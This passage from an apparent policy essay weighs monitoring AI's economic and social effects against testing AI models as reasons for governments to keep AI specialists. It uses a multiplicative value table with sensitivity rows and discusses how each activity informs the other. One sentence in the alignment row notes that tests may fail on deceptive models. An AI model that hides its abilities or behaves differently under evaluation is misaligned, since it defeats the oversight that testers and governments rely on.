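| **Value** | **8** | **4** |

Monitoring wins by two to one in this example, mainly because it addresses more harm and because developers would do most of the testing themselves. But the ranking is fragile. Because the formula multiplies the four numbers, halving any one of monitoring's is enough to produce a tie. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

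| Changed assumption | Effects monitoring | Model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Governments rarely respond to monitoring (0.4 becomes 0.1) | 2 | 4 |
| Statistics offices can do most monitoring without AI specialists (0.4 becomes 0.1) | 2 | 4 |
| Misuse could do four times as much harm (50 becomes 200) | 8 | 16 |
| Slow social harm is ten times as large (100 becomes 1,000) | 80 | 4 |
| There is a 5% chance that alignment is hard, which puts 2,000 units of harm at stake for testing | 8 | 11.8 |

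The first two changes are the most plausible. Britain and the United States have not committed to acting on their measurements, and economists without AI training have produced much of the evidence so far. Either change would make testing the stronger reason for keeping AI specialists, even if alignment is easy. But someone who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the size of the harm would consider monitoring a much stronger reason than testing, unless the chance of useful action was close to zero.

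In the last row, the harm at stake for testing is an average over the two possibilities:

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 147.5

A much smaller chance that alignment is hard would also reverse the ranking. With these numbers, testing overtakes monitoring once that chance exceeds about 2.6%. The row's estimate for testing is generous because it is based on the assumption that tests would work as well on deceptive models as on honest ones.

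Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations as a guide to policy. They argue that there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the figures are only personal judgments and can differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that nobody should set a budget from the table, but it can show which assumptions lead people to different conclusions. For example, two officials might agree on all four numbers for testing but disagree about monitoring because one expects the Treasury to ignore its results.

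The formula also compares whole programmes, while ministers more often decide where to put the next ten specialists. If a hundred people already test models and three study effects, the next recruit may well do more good studying effects, even if testing is the more valuable programme overall. British ministers should take this argument seriously, because Britain has put far more money into AISI than into the AI Economics Institute.

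### What each activity gives the other

The two activities also make each other more useful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes forecasts of AI's effects as drawing on trends in AI's abilities, usage data and tests in real settings. If tests show that AI agents can now complete most of a bookkeeper's tasks but few of a nurse's, officials can watch bookkeeping more closely, ask firms about it in the next survey and start planning help for trainees.

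Knowing where to look has a statistical benefit as well. If an agency checked all 412 of Britain's official occupational groups for changes in employment at the usual 5% level of significance, and nothing had really changed, it should still expect this many false alarms:

412 × 0.05 ≈ 21

If tests of AI models first narrowed the list to ten occupations, the agency should expect only half a false alarm on average. It might miss job losses in occupations left off the list, so it would still need to check those occasionally.

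Monitoring improves testing in return. If tests show that AI can do a job but employment in that job keeps growing, the tests may have missed part of the work, or employers may have a good reason to keep people. Testers can also use reports of real frauds to decide which scams to simulate. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people actually use AI, and testers need that information as much as statisticians do.

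Some decisions still depend much more on one kind of evidence than on the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policy respond to demonstrations of what AI can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, and that economic adjustment policy respond to observed economic effects. A government that had only tests might retrain workers whose jobs were safe. If it had only employment data, it might not learn about a biological weapon until people were admitted to hospital.

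Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an American bill that would support both kinds of work. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to hire licensed auditors to judge whether the developers' precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate. It would also launch several efforts to understand AI's effects on the labour market.

Not every country needs to test AI models itself, but each has to measure AI's effects within its own borders. A model has much the same abilities in Portugal as in Britain, so Portugal could use British test results. Burnham has offered other countries access to AISI's expertise, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But British employment figures can't show whether Portuguese firms have stopped hiring graduates, and effects will differ between countries with different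 industries, wages and languages.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which is about the Global South, complains that the new AI safety institutes have no mandate to measure the effects of systems already in use. This is too sweeping for Britain, where AISI has a Societal Resilience team, but it matters most for countries that no developer would consult before releasing a model. For them, monitoring is probably the better reason to hire a few AI specialists, whether or not alignment is easy. Britain and the United States have more reason to both monitor effects and test models, because other countries depend on their tests.
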